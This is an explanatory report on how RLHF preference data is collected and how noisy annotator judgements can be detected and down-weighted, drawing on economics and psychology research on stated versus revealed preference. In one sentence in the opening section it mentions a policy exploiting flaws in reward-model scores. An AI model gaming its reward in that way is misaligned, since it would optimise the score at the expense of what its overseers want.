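# Detecting and down-weighting noisy human feedback in preference data

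## How human choices train AI models, and what counts as noise

Preference data records which of two or more AI responses a person judged better. Companies that build chatbots use it to teach a language model qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as tact, clarity or good sense about what to refuse. This kind of training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The people who supply the judgements, called annotators, are mostly contract workers, though ordinary users also contribute when they press a thumbs-up button or pick between two answers.

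Some recorded choices are unreliable because annotators misclick, guess when they are tired, or sometimes have no view about which answer is better. Researchers therefore try to identify these choices and give them less influence on the model. One way to find unreliable choices is to compare each choice with the same person's scores, written reasons, and stated priorities.

### From a click to a trained model

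Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, follow one comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's reactions to many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that this was true as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer, and that choice, stored with the question and both answers, is one label.

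Developers collect thousands of such labels and fit a reward model to them. This is usually a pretrained language model with its output layer replaced, so that it returns a single number for any prompt and response. Fitting adjusts the reward model until the responses people chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. The chatbot, which practitioners call the policy, then writes new responses. The reward model scores these in place of human annotators, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the starting model limits how much the policy can exploit flaws in the scores, including any the reward model learned from mistakes in the labels.

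Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, so a wrong label trains the policy to favour the worse response.

Both routes usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical rule from 1952 that links comparisons to scores. If response A has score r_A and response B has score r_B, then

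P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons alone cannot show whether both responses were good or both were bad. To fit the scores, developers minimise the average over all labels of

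loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Suppose the reward model already scores the Ramaphosa answer 2 points above the Zuma answer. A label that agrees produces a loss of 0.13 and a push of size 0.12 to widen that lead. If the annotator selects "Jacob Zuma" by mistake, the loss is 2.13 and the push has size 0.88 in the opposite direction, about 7.4 times as strong as the push from a correct label. The more a label contradicts the model's scores, the larger the loss, so a reversed label on an easy pair produces a large one.

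Correct labels normally outnumber reversed ones, but the reversed ones still weaken the preference the model learns. If one label in five were reversed at random (a flip rate, ε, of 0.2), a best-fitting score lead of 2 would shrink to about 1. The order of the two answers would stay the same for any ε below one half. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, prove more generally that the expected training loss on any example is a mixture of the loss against the right label and the loss against the wrong one, weighted by the chance of error on that example. Ordinary training minimises the whole mixture, so it fits the errors too, and a policy trained on the resulting scores can inherit them.

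### Four things that go by the name of noise

Label noise means recorded choices that differ from what the annotator would choose with care and a full understanding of the task. This definition best fits slips, where the annotator has a sound view but records the wrong choice. Slips were easy to make in HH-RLHF, a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes how workers in one part of the project tried to provoke harmful responses and had to select the *more* harmful of two. Anyone who clicked the less harmful response out of habit recorded the opposite of their judgement.

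Low effort is different because the annotator has not formed a judgement at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a PRISM annotator who scored the same useless response, a word-for-word echo of the prompt, at 47 out of 100 on one occasion and 1 on another. The 47 looks like a score given without reading the response. Low effort can also leave a pattern. An annotator who habitually picks the first response will seem to change their mind when the order changes.

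In another case from the same study, an annotator scored the exchange "Hello" and "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. More care would not have helped. Survey researchers call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the matter. The definition of label noise fits this case poorly, since there may be no right label for the recorded one to reverse.

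Even attentive, confident annotators may be consistently biased towards features that have little to do with quality. Lambert's *Preference Data* lists the common ones: length, formatting habits, agreement with what the user already believes, and the first words of a response, which can sway judgment of the rest. Biased annotators may make the same choices from one week to the next, so retesting them may not reveal the bias.

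These are worth distinguishing because collecting more labels helps with some of them and not with others. If each annotator independently makes an accidental mistake on 10% of choices, the majority of three annotators is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the majority of five 0.9%. The mistakes have no common direction, so they tend to cancel out. A reward model gets much of the same benefit without repeated labels for the same comparison, because it fits one set of parameters to many similar comparisons.

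If six in ten annotators prefer the longer answer even where the shorter one is right, a single label is wrong 60% of the time, the majority of five is wrong 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is wrong about 98% of the time. Adding labels then increases confidence in the wrong answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that errors fade as data accumulates if they are independent and centred on a stable preference, but a persistent shift in one direction can survive even if every annotator works alone. They hypothesise that strain could cause such a shift. Annotators worn down by distressing material might come to reward different replies, and colleagues under the same conditions might shift in the same direction. They propose a way to test this but have not shown that it happens.

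Low effort and non-attitudes can add either random noise or systematic bias. Random answers dilute the data but eventually average out. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on a 100-point scale. Leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The link between inconsistency and lower ratings may be partly an artefact of the scale, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, and the study cannot show which verdicts were right. Still, the results are evidence against assuming that careless answers cancel out.

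### How much human preference data remains, and who can see it

Developers can now also get feedback from software that checks mathematical answers or runs code, and from AI models that compare responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that human preference data may matter less as a result, but argue that it remains central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation.

Company documents show that human preference data is still in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September, mentions workers who help improve its models through "preference selection". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data among the material for Claude Opus 5 and adds that the company may train on chats where users press a feedback button. Neither document gives a quantity. The Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Anthropic通过Marlin项目用1000名软件工程师训练Claude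 Code提升代码质量* (2026), which relays Business Insider, reports that about 1,000 software engineers are paid $280 for a task of roughly an hour, in which they compare code from two models and pick the output they prefer, to improve Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code.

The work is also changing. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) follows a former journalist who took a job with the data company Mercor, where hundreds of people wrote exemplary answers and long lists of criteria for a good answer. Her managers called the buyer only "the client", and she never learned whose AI she was training.

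Nobody outside the industry can say how much is spent on preference data in total. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, but that sum covers much more than preference data. Lambert puts a small preference-data contract at around $500,000, with deliveries over perhaps six weeks and much of the early batches thrown away. Lambert also says the balance between human and AI feedback in the latest models is unknown, and as of 2026 no open model comes with both its full human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. The largest recent releases of human preference data are in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

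Researchers keep using the same few public collections. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (November 2026) draws on HH-RLHF, Community Alignment and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous models. It is hard to say how noisy these collections are. Pan and colleagues ran Cleanlab, a program that flags labels to which a trained model assigns low probability, and it flagged 3.6% of HelpSteer, 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a set built from votes on Reddit. The SHP count likely includes many close calls and honest disagreements, since a true error rate of 48% would make the votes little better than coin tosses. Pan and colleagues also model each response separately rather than as part of a pair, so a good response that lost to a better one may show up as an error.

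Better estimates would need information that is mostly missing from public datasets. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that only some datasets identify which annotator made each choice, and that time on task, breaks and workload are usually missing. Detail about the judgement itself can also be lost. Anthropic's early interface let annotators mark how strongly they preferred one response on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which response they preferred.

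### Stated and revealed preference

When a dataset records more than the click, the extra material is often something the annotator said. Economists call what a person says they want or value a stated preference, and what their choices imply they want a revealed preference. In annotation, a stated preference takes the form of a score, a reason or a declared priority. The label in a preference dataset counts as a revealed preference, although it is weaker evidence than a purchase because the annotator spends nothing by clicking. Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* also cites the economist Amartya Sen's objection that a choice is not the same thing as a preference, as a reason not to treat labels as a direct reading of what people want. Neither kind of evidence automatically overrules the other, but the two are useful together because they come from the same person and should agree.

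The simplest comparison is between an annotator's scores and their choices. Suppose an annotator gives the "Jacob Zuma" answer 80 out of 100 and the Ramaphosa answer 60, then picks Ramaphosa. At least one of those records should be rechecked, and the choice gets a mismatch flag, which means it conflicts with something else the same person said.

Written reasons can conflict with choices too. Someone selects "Jacob Zuma" and explains that they wanted the up-to-date answer. That reason fits the other response, so they more likely selected the wrong one by accident than preferred it.

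Comparing an annotator's stated priorities with their choices requires many choices from that person. For example, an annotator might say that accuracy matters most and length hardly at all. A statistical model fitted to two hundred of their choices might then show that length predicts what they pick better than accuracy does, even if no single choice looks wrong. This comparison may expose a consistent bias that other comparisons miss, because an annotator who is drawn to long answers may also score them higher and write sincere reasons for preferring them.

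A mismatch flag marks a conflict between a person's choice and their scores, which may not be an error. People can choose A over B and still give B the higher score without being careless. Psychologists produced this result in the laboratory decades before chatbots were trained.

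## What economics and psychology found about saying and choosing

Economists have long trusted what people buy over what they say, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson gave them a theory for doing so. Earlier accounts of demand started from utility, an amount of satisfaction that nobody could measure. Samuelson's *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* started from purchases. A shopper who buys basket A when the same money would have bought basket B has revealed a preference for A. The theory is testable because it requires that this shopper never buy B when A is also affordable, a condition economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference.

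Suppose a shopper has $10, enough for either six apples and two loaves of bread or two apples and four loaves, and she buys the first basket. The next week apples cost more, and she buys the second. She breaks the axiom only if she could still have afforded the first. An economist who knows her budget and the prices can check this without asking her anything.

In the older theory, preferences explained choices. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts with choices and treats preferences only as a formal way of representing them. Taken strictly, this leaves almost no room for label noise. An annotator who clicks "Jacob Zuma" by accident has revealed a preference for "Jacob Zuma", and only a later choice that contradicts it could cast doubt on that preference.

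Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, objected that people choose things for reasons other than preferring them. His main example was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither confessed. Prisoners who keep silent because they follow a moral rule behave exactly like prisoners who care about each other's sentences, so an observer cannot tell from their silence what they want. In a later example of Sen's, a polite guest takes an apple when there are two in the bowl but leaves the last one. Her choices look inconsistent, since a second apple should not make her prefer the first to nothing, but she wants an apple in both cases. Sen thought economists had exaggerated the difficulty of learning about preferences by asking people and understated the difficulty of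 inferring them from behaviour.

### What people say they would pay

Economists use surveys to value some goods because there is no behaviour that shows what people would pay for them. Loomis (2014), in *Strategies for Overcoming Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Surveys*, gives the example of wolves in Yellowstone National Park before the government reintroduced them. Someone might gladly pay just to know that wolves live there, but no purchase would show it. In a contingent valuation survey, interviewers describe the good, name a price and ask whether the respondent would pay it. They vary the price from person to person, and the share who say yes at each price gives a demand curve. The method became prominent in the 1980s, when American governments gained the power to sue for environmental damage, and researchers used it after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Researchers still commonly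 ask the question as a single yes-or-no vote in a hypothetical referendum, as Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025) note in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*.

People tend to say they would pay more than they actually do, which economists call hypothetical bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues) compiled 83 comparisons from 28 studies that used the same method to collect hypothetical and real payments. The median stated value was 1.35 times the real one, but a few studies found much larger gaps, up to a factor of 25, which raised the mean to 2.60. Loomis cites two other meta-analyses with medians of about 3, and attributes the difference partly to their including studies of how much money people would demand to give something up. The gap is smaller for consumer goods. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for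 consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) found an average gap of 21% across 77 studies, with larger gaps for expensive products.

These reviews disagree about whether asking people to choose gives answers closer to their real behaviour than asking them for a number. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when respondents answered by choosing, for example by voting yes or no. Schmidt and Bijmolt found about 10 percentage points more bias in methods that infer a price from choices between products than in methods that ask for a price directly, which contradicts the usual advice in marketing.

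Real payments can mislead too. A person who values a clean river may donate nothing and hope that others will, so donations can understate how much people value it. Survey answers usually overstate value, but they can also understate it. Loomis describes a study in which hunters understated the value of deer and elk licences by about half, possibly to discourage officials from raising the fee. When survey answers and payments differ, at least one of them is a poor measure of value, and working out which requires some knowledge of people's incentives.

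### Asking people how sure they are

The fix most relevant to annotation is a follow-up question about certainty. Blomquist, Blumenschein and Johannesson (2009), in *Eliciting Willingness to Pay without Bias using Follow-up Certainty Statements*, tested it on a diabetes management programme run by local pharmacists. Interviewers asked 91 patients whether they would buy the programme at one of three prices, $15, $40 or $80. They gave another 90 patients the chance to buy it on the spot. Everyone who said yes to the hypothetical offer then had to circle "probably sure" or "definitely sure".

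Of the 91, 41 (45%) said yes, but only 22 (24%) were definitely sure. Among the patients with a real offer, 23 of 90 (26%) bought the programme, so treating every "probably sure" yes as a no brought the survey result close to the actual purchase rate. Answers of no needed no correction. In three experiments that made people an imaginary offer and then a real one, none of the 212 people who refused the imaginary offer accepted the real one.

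Matching totals does not prove that the recoding picked out the right individuals, since different patients received the two offers. Blomquist and colleagues also had data on 118 people who had said yes to chocolates, sunglasses or a cholesterol programme and then received a real offer of the same thing. From these they estimated the chance that a yes turns into a purchase:

P(buys, having said yes) = Φ(−4.635 + 0.530c + 1.869q).

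Here c is the person's certainty on a scale from 0 to 10, and q is the proportion of yes answers at that price, which is higher when the price is low. Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts the formula's value into a probability, as the logistic function would. For the diabetes programme at $80, q was 0.17, so a yes with a certainty of 10 has an 84% chance of becoming a purchase. The chance falls to 47% at a certainty of 8 and to 5% at a certainty of 5.

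Blomquist and colleagues used the formula to set a cut-off, which was 8.15 for this price. They counted every yes above it as true and every yes below it as a no. Researchers could also keep the probabilities and give a doubtful yes less weight, which is closer to down-weighting.

Other methods try to reduce the bias before the person answers. A "cheap talk" script warns respondents that people in earlier surveys overstated what they would pay. Some researchers ask respondents to sign an oath to answer honestly. Others make the survey consequential by giving respondents reason to believe their answers will affect a real decision. Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding hypothetical bias*, reviewed 131 studies and found that cheap talk, consequentiality and certainty questions all reduced the bias. In Loomis's count of individual tests, certainty recoding eliminated the bias in six of ten estimates,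 reduced it in two and overcorrected in two, while cheap talk eliminated it in three of eight. Recoding's weak point is the cut-off, which researchers can set with confidence only if they have some real purchases to compare with the answers.

Annotators spend no money when they give a score or make a choice, so both are closer to answering a survey than to buying something. Asking annotators how certain they are might still help to sort their answers, but there is no particular reason to use a cut-off taken from pharmacy customers.

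### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people's words and choices can disagree even when they take both seriously, so hypothetical bias is not the only cause. They designed pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, for an average payoff of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2, for an average payoff of $3.94.

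In the first experiment 173 male students went through 12 such pairs, picked the bet they would rather play in each, and marked how strongly they preferred it. After about an hour of other work they saw the bets again, one at a time. This time they imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. Anyone who prefers the safe bet should put a higher price on it. For six pairs that had no bets in common, the answers were:

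| | Higher price for safe bet | Higher price for long shot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chose safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

The students chose the safe bet about half the time, and when they did, they usually put a higher price on the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 (73%) did so every time they chose the safe bet. They were not indifferent between the bets. On a four-point scale, their average strength of preference for the safe bet was 3.10 when the price later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when it agreed.

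Lichtenstein and Slovic checked whether mistakes alone could produce this table. Suppose each student has one true preference per pair, which favours the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes misreports it, with one error rate for choices and another for prices. Label the cells of the table a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row. Whatever the two error rates are, it follows that

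p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c)).

The left side is at most 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. The value from the table is about 0.29, and the other two experiments also gave values above 0.25, so no combination of true preferences and independent errors fits the data.

The third experiment ruled out most of the remaining other explanations for the reversals. Fourteen students played for real money on a roulette wheel, answered every question three times, and heard their earlier answers before giving a final one. Eleven of them still reversed at least once. In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one student had chosen the safe bet all three times, but had priced it at 400 points each time and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. Retesting only his choices or only his prices would not have revealed the conflict. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference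 in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

Their explanation is that people use the information differently in the two tasks. To price a bet, a person starts from the amount to win, which is already in dollars, and adjusts downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. When choosing, a person has no such starting point and can compare the two bets directly. The second experiment supports this account. Across 49 pairs, the students chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss and 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one, but the difference in losses had no such effect on prices. The relative size of the prizes affected prices but had almost no relation to choices. One student said his valuation of the long shot changed "because it wasn't being compared with something".

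It is harder to tell whether the students had made an error. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 who had played for money and pressed them to remove the contradiction. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after seeing how someone could exploit their answers to take points from them repeatedly, and two refused to change anything. The interviewers pushed harder as they went on, so some of the nine who changed their answers may have just given in to the pressure.

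A comparison of annotators' scores with their choices therefore has to allow for conflicts that are not mistakes. Scoring responses one at a time and picking between two of them are different tasks, and an annotator may weigh the same qualities differently in each. The effect may be weaker than it was with bets, because a score out of 100 looks more like a rating of how attractive a bet is than like a price. Lichtenstein and Slovic had found in earlier work that such ratings depend mainly on the odds, as choices do. The gambling experiments give no estimate of how often annotators' scores and choices would conflict for AI responses.

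The direction of the conflicts between scores and choices is a better clue to their cause than their number. Random slips usually produce conflicts in both directions. If annotators often choose the shorter response while giving the longer one a higher score, and almost never do the opposite, the more likely explanation is that length counts for more in scoring than in choosing. Mismatch flags would then fall mostly on honest choices of shorter responses, and down-weighting those choices would teach the reward model to favour longer responses.

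### Combining two sources with different amounts of noise

Transport planners needed to combine records of journeys people had made with survey answers about journeys they would make if a new service existed. Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa did this in *Estimation of Switching Models from Revealed Preferences and Stated Intentions* (1990) by assuming that both kinds of data reflect the same tastes but contain different amounts of noise.

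For two options and logistic errors, let Δx be the differences between A and B on each feature, such as minutes and dollars, and let β be the weights people give those features. Then

P(A over B in a real choice) = σ(β·Δx)

P(A over B in a survey answer) = σ(μβ·Δx).

The scale parameter μ is the spread of the random part in real choices divided by its spread in survey answers. If the random part has twice the spread in survey answers, μ is 0.5. The analyst finds the β and μ that make the combined data most probable, without having to decide beforehand which source is noisier. The estimate of μ can be above 1, which would mean that real choices are noisier.

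Suppose that real journeys, analysed alone, give a weight of 0.10 to each minute saved and 0.40 to each dollar saved, while survey answers give 0.05 and 0.20. In both sources a minute is worth 25 cents. The survey weights are half the size because the answers are noisier, so μ is 0.5. If a train costs the same as the bus and saves 20 minutes, its lead is 0.10 × 20 = 2 in real journeys and 0.05 × 20 = 1 in the survey, so 88% of travellers should take the train in practice and 73% should pick it in the survey.

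Noisier answers then get less weight without a separate rule. A traveller who actually takes the slower bus contradicts the model and pulls on that lead with a force of 0.88, the same as the mistaken label in the earlier Zuma example. A respondent who picks the bus in the survey pulls with a force of 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.37. When the options are nearly equal, a survey answer carries μ² times as much information about β as a real choice, which here is a quarter.

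All this assumes that the two sources share tastes. If the survey had given a minute and a dollar the same weight, 0.05 each, a minute would be worth a dollar there, and no value of μ could reconcile that with 25 cents. In 1993, Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere described a test that compares how well the data fit when both sources share β with how well they fit when each has its own. A much worse fit with a shared β is evidence against shared tastes. Preference reversals violate the assumption, because people give prizes more weight when they set prices than when they choose. An analyst who skipped the test could mistake a difference in tastes for noise and discount one source for the wrong reason.

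A low μ can come from carelessness, but it may also mean that respondents were considering something the analyst left out of Δx, such as whether the train had seats.

### Recovering the weights behind a judge's decisions

Psychologists have used a method called policy capturing to estimate how much weight an individual gives to each piece of information when making a judgment. A judge, such as a doctor or a personnel manager, rates many cases described by the same few types of facts, called cues. The researcher then regresses the ratings on the cues. The coefficients estimate how much each cue affected the judge's ratings, and the researcher can compare them with the weights the judge claims to use.

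A hypothetical manager rates 100 job applicants using their test results, references and experience. A regression of the ratings on these three cues, all put on a common scale, gives coefficients of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.05, or 75%, 19% and 6% of their total. When asked to divide 100 points among the cues by importance, the manager gives 40 to tests, 35 to references and 25 to experience. Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies that made this kind of comparison in 1971 and found that judges typically underestimated how much they relied on a few cues and overstated the importance of minor ones.

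One explanation is that people have limited access to the causes of their own judgements, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson later argued. Another is that dividing up points is an unfamiliar task. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found around 1990 that many people who did badly at stating their weights could still recognise their own captured policy among those of other judges, which suggests they had more insight than they could express in numbers.

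If applicants with good test results also tend to have good references, a regression cannot reliably estimate the weight given to each, so researchers often construct cases in which the two cues vary independently. The regression weights also depend on the range of cases, so a manager who cares a great deal about honesty will appear to give it no weight if every applicant is honest.

Policy capturing grew out of the lens model of Egon Brunswik, a psychologist who pictured people as seeing the world through imperfect cues. The model places the judge on one side of the cues and the true outcome on the other, with a regression for each. In the simplest version, where the regressions capture everything systematic, the judge's accuracy is

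r = G × R_e × R_s.

R_e measures how well the cues can predict the outcome. R_s measures how closely the judge's ratings follow the judge's captured policy. G is the correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, so it is high when the judge weighs the cues in roughly the right way. If G is 0.9, R_e is 0.8 and R_s is 0.7, accuracy is 0.50. If the judge applied the same weights with perfect consistency, accuracy would rise to 0.72.

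A judge can have sensible priorities but apply them inconsistently. In 1970, Lewis Goldberg showed that this makes judgements less accurate, using clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from a personality test. Regression models of the psychologists' judgements were usually slightly more accurate than the psychologists themselves, because the models applied the same weights every time.

Preference data rarely include a true outcome, so G and R_e usually can't be calculated. R_s can be calculated from just the judge's ratings and the cues. A low R_s may reflect carelessness, but it may also result from a sensible rule that a weighted sum cannot express, such as rejecting any applicant who lied, however strong the rest of the application.

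### When choices fail to show what people want

John Beshears, James Choi, David Laibson and Brigitte Madrian addressed Sen's problem more practically in *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (2008). They distinguished revealed preferences, which explain what people do, from normative preferences, which represent people's actual interests, and named five conditions that tend to make the two differ.

Passive choices are weak evidence of what people want. Employees whose company enrols them in a savings plan, for example, often stay at whatever contribution rate the company set. An annotation form that opens with one response already selected would create the same doubt. Complexity and limited experience also make choices less informative, whether a person is comparing pension funds or is a new annotator comparing two long pieces of code. Marketing by third parties with an interest in the result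 has the same effect. Similarly, a chatbot response can be confident and flattering enough that annotators choose it over one with better content. Finally, people choose badly between present and future, as when they intend to save but keep putting it off. An annotator might likewise enjoy an answer that agrees with them when one that corrects them would serve them better.

Beshears and colleagues suggested that economists still use choices as evidence, but give more weight to those people make actively and after experience. They also suggested using people's reports of their own goals as further evidence, but warned that these reports can be biased and that the wording of a question can change the answer.

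## Comparing scores with choices

To compare an annotator's scores with their choices, an analyst turns the scores into an implied choice. This is the response with the higher score, or a tie if the scores are equal. The implied and recorded choices may match, one may be a tie while the other favours a response, or they may favour opposite responses, which is an outright reversal.

Developers have collected both scores and choices from the same people for years. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's 2022 paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, shows a form on which labellers scored each output from 1 to 7 and then ranked all the outputs for the same prompt.

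### Designing the comparison

The same annotator has to supply both the scores and the choice. If one annotator scores and another chooses, a conflict may mean only that they disagree.

Scoring first makes annotators consider each response separately, but someone who chooses a minute later can just pick whichever got the higher score. Lichtenstein and Slovic put an hour of other work between their two tasks, which makes copying harder but means people have to read everything twice. *ImageReward* (2023), a project that collected preferences between AI-generated images, instead used software that rejected any ranking that contradicted the annotator's earlier scores. This may have prompted people to correct some slips, but it left no mismatches to find later. An annotator who unknowingly gave an image the wrong score would have had to rank it wrongly too.

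Showing people both responses during scoring has a similar drawback. They are already comparing the responses as they score, so agreement between their scores and their choice is weaker evidence that the choice is sound. However, *MENLO* (2025), which tested AI evaluators on responses in 47 languages, found that the evaluators scored more reliably when they saw two responses together.

On a narrow scale, many pairs tie. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, describe an annotator who judges quality precisely, then rounds up to a whole number. Responses worth 3.1 and 3.9 both score 4, while responses worth 3.9 and 4.1 get different scores despite being much closer in quality. Scores also tend to bunch near the top. In *Before the Action* (2026), which graded language models' hypotheses from 1 to 5, at least 95% of the scores in scientific subjects were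 4 or higher. A 100-point scale allows finer distinctions, but small gaps on it mean little. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that each PRISM annotator gave to pairs of similar exchanges, and the median annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points on more than half of the pairs.

Developers also differ on whether annotators may declare a tie. OpenAI encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) offered no tie option, to make annotators look harder for small differences. However, this forces annotators who have no preference to record one anyway. Asking how strong the preference is helps, because an analyst can then treat "slightly better" with more caution than "much better".

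### Where a 60% disagreement comes from

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, found that scores and choices disagreed on about 60% of pairs. They used 500 pairs of responses from Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot, and hired workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. In one task workers scored single responses from 1 to 7, and in the other they chose the better of two or marked them as equal. The results were:

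| | Marked equal | Chose response 1 | Chose response 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Higher score for response 1 | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Higher score for response 2 | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

Scores and choices match in 40.6% of pairs. In another 45.0%, one task gave a tie and the other a winner, and in 14.2% the two tasks gave opposite winners. Where both tasks gave a winner, it was the same one 65.8% of the time.

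Some of this agreement would occur by chance. If scores and choices were unrelated but kept the same totals, they would match with probability

0.408 × 0.309 + 0.291 × 0.320 + 0.300 × 0.371 = 0.33.

The observed 40.6% is not far above that. Ties explain only part of the low agreement. When both tasks give a winner, agreement is 65.8%, which is modestly above the roughly 50% expected by chance.

The scores and choices favored different responses in a third of the pairs where both gave a winner. An appendix to the study reports that 13 workers did the scoring and a different 13 did the choosing, so these reversals are not evidence that individual workers contradicted themselves. The table also pools three people's answers for each task, which can create reversals by itself. Suppose three people score response A at 7, 4 and 4 and response B at 3, 5 and 5, and each chooses the response they scored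 higher. A has the higher average, 5 against 4.3, but B wins the vote by two to one, even though nobody contradicted themselves.

The table therefore cannot show how often annotators contradict themselves, and 14.2% is not an estimate of how many mismatch flags a project should expect. Much of the conflict could be ordinary disagreement between people. Bansal and colleagues also compared one worker's choices with the majority choice of three others and found 62.7% agreement, with half credit when only one side was a tie. The same method gives 63.1% for the table of scores and choices. The table's labels should be steadier than one worker's because they were pooled, so switching from scoring to choosing may still have had some effect, but the study cannot separate that effect from differences between the workers.

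The study's data from GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, are better evidence that the format itself matters, because the same model both scored and chose. In 8.9% of about 42,000 comparisons, the model chose the response it had scored lower. The two formats agreed on 61.6% of the pairs where both gave a winner. The model ran at a setting that removes nearly all randomness from its answers, so chance explains little of the disagreement. *TrustJudge* (2025) documents the same kind of conflict in other AI judges.

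The difference carried over into training. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its scores, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses to new prompts. When people compared these picks with a reference model's responses, the choice-trained model's picks won 45.1% of the time and the score-trained model's picks won 39.2%. This advantage disappeared when people scored the responses instead. A developer who evaluates a model in the same format used to train it may therefore overestimate the improvement.

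Written explanations from a smaller group of workers suggest that people who score a response may check it against the task, while people who choose between responses may look for whatever sets one apart. In one example, both responses were attempts at a fill-in-the-blank question about peeling, and both broke the instructions. The scorers gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2, mostly because of the rules it broke. But two of the three choosers picked the second, and one of them called the first "kind of boring in comparison". The scorers and choosers were again different people, so the example illustrates the idea but doesn't test it.

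### When the same people score and choose

The annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference scored two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities, chose one as slightly better, better or much better, and then explained the choice in writing. They could also reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people usually judged each pair. Wang and colleagues pooled their answers and found a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness scores.

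The agreement is much closer than in the Mechanical Turk experiment, but it probably overstates how well one person's scores predict that person's choices. Pooling discarded outlying answers and averaged out much of the noise in the rest. The annotators had also just scored the responses when they chose between them, so they could easily make their choices match their scores.

Even so, annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores, or about 12% of the dataset. Another 7.4% of the dataset had unequal scores but no overall preference, probably because annotators who disagreed cancelled each other out. A rule that flagged every difference between the recorded choice and the one implied by the scores would mark about a fifth of the dataset, not counting outright reversals.

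A comparison should not be flagged when the annotator gave both responses the same score but firmly chose one. One response can be better than another even if both fall in the same band of a five-point scale, and the choice then records a difference that the scale is too coarse to show. Some of these choices in HelpSteer2-Preference came from a guideline to prefer the shorter response if the two were otherwise tied. Those choices are correct under the instructions, but a reward model trained on them may learn to reward brevity more than the annotators value it.

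*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (2017) compares scores and rankings from the same reviewers at a machine-learning conference. They scored papers from 1 to 5 on quality, novelty, impact and clarity, and later ranked the papers they had read. On each feature, reviewers gave the same score to both papers in more than 30% of pairs. The median of a reviewer's four scores agreed with the ranking in about 90% of cases, presumably leaving out ties. This suggests that people who judge carefully contradict themselves much less often than the Mechanical Turk figures might imply, though reviewers are experts and spend far longer on a paper than annotators do on a chatbot's answer.

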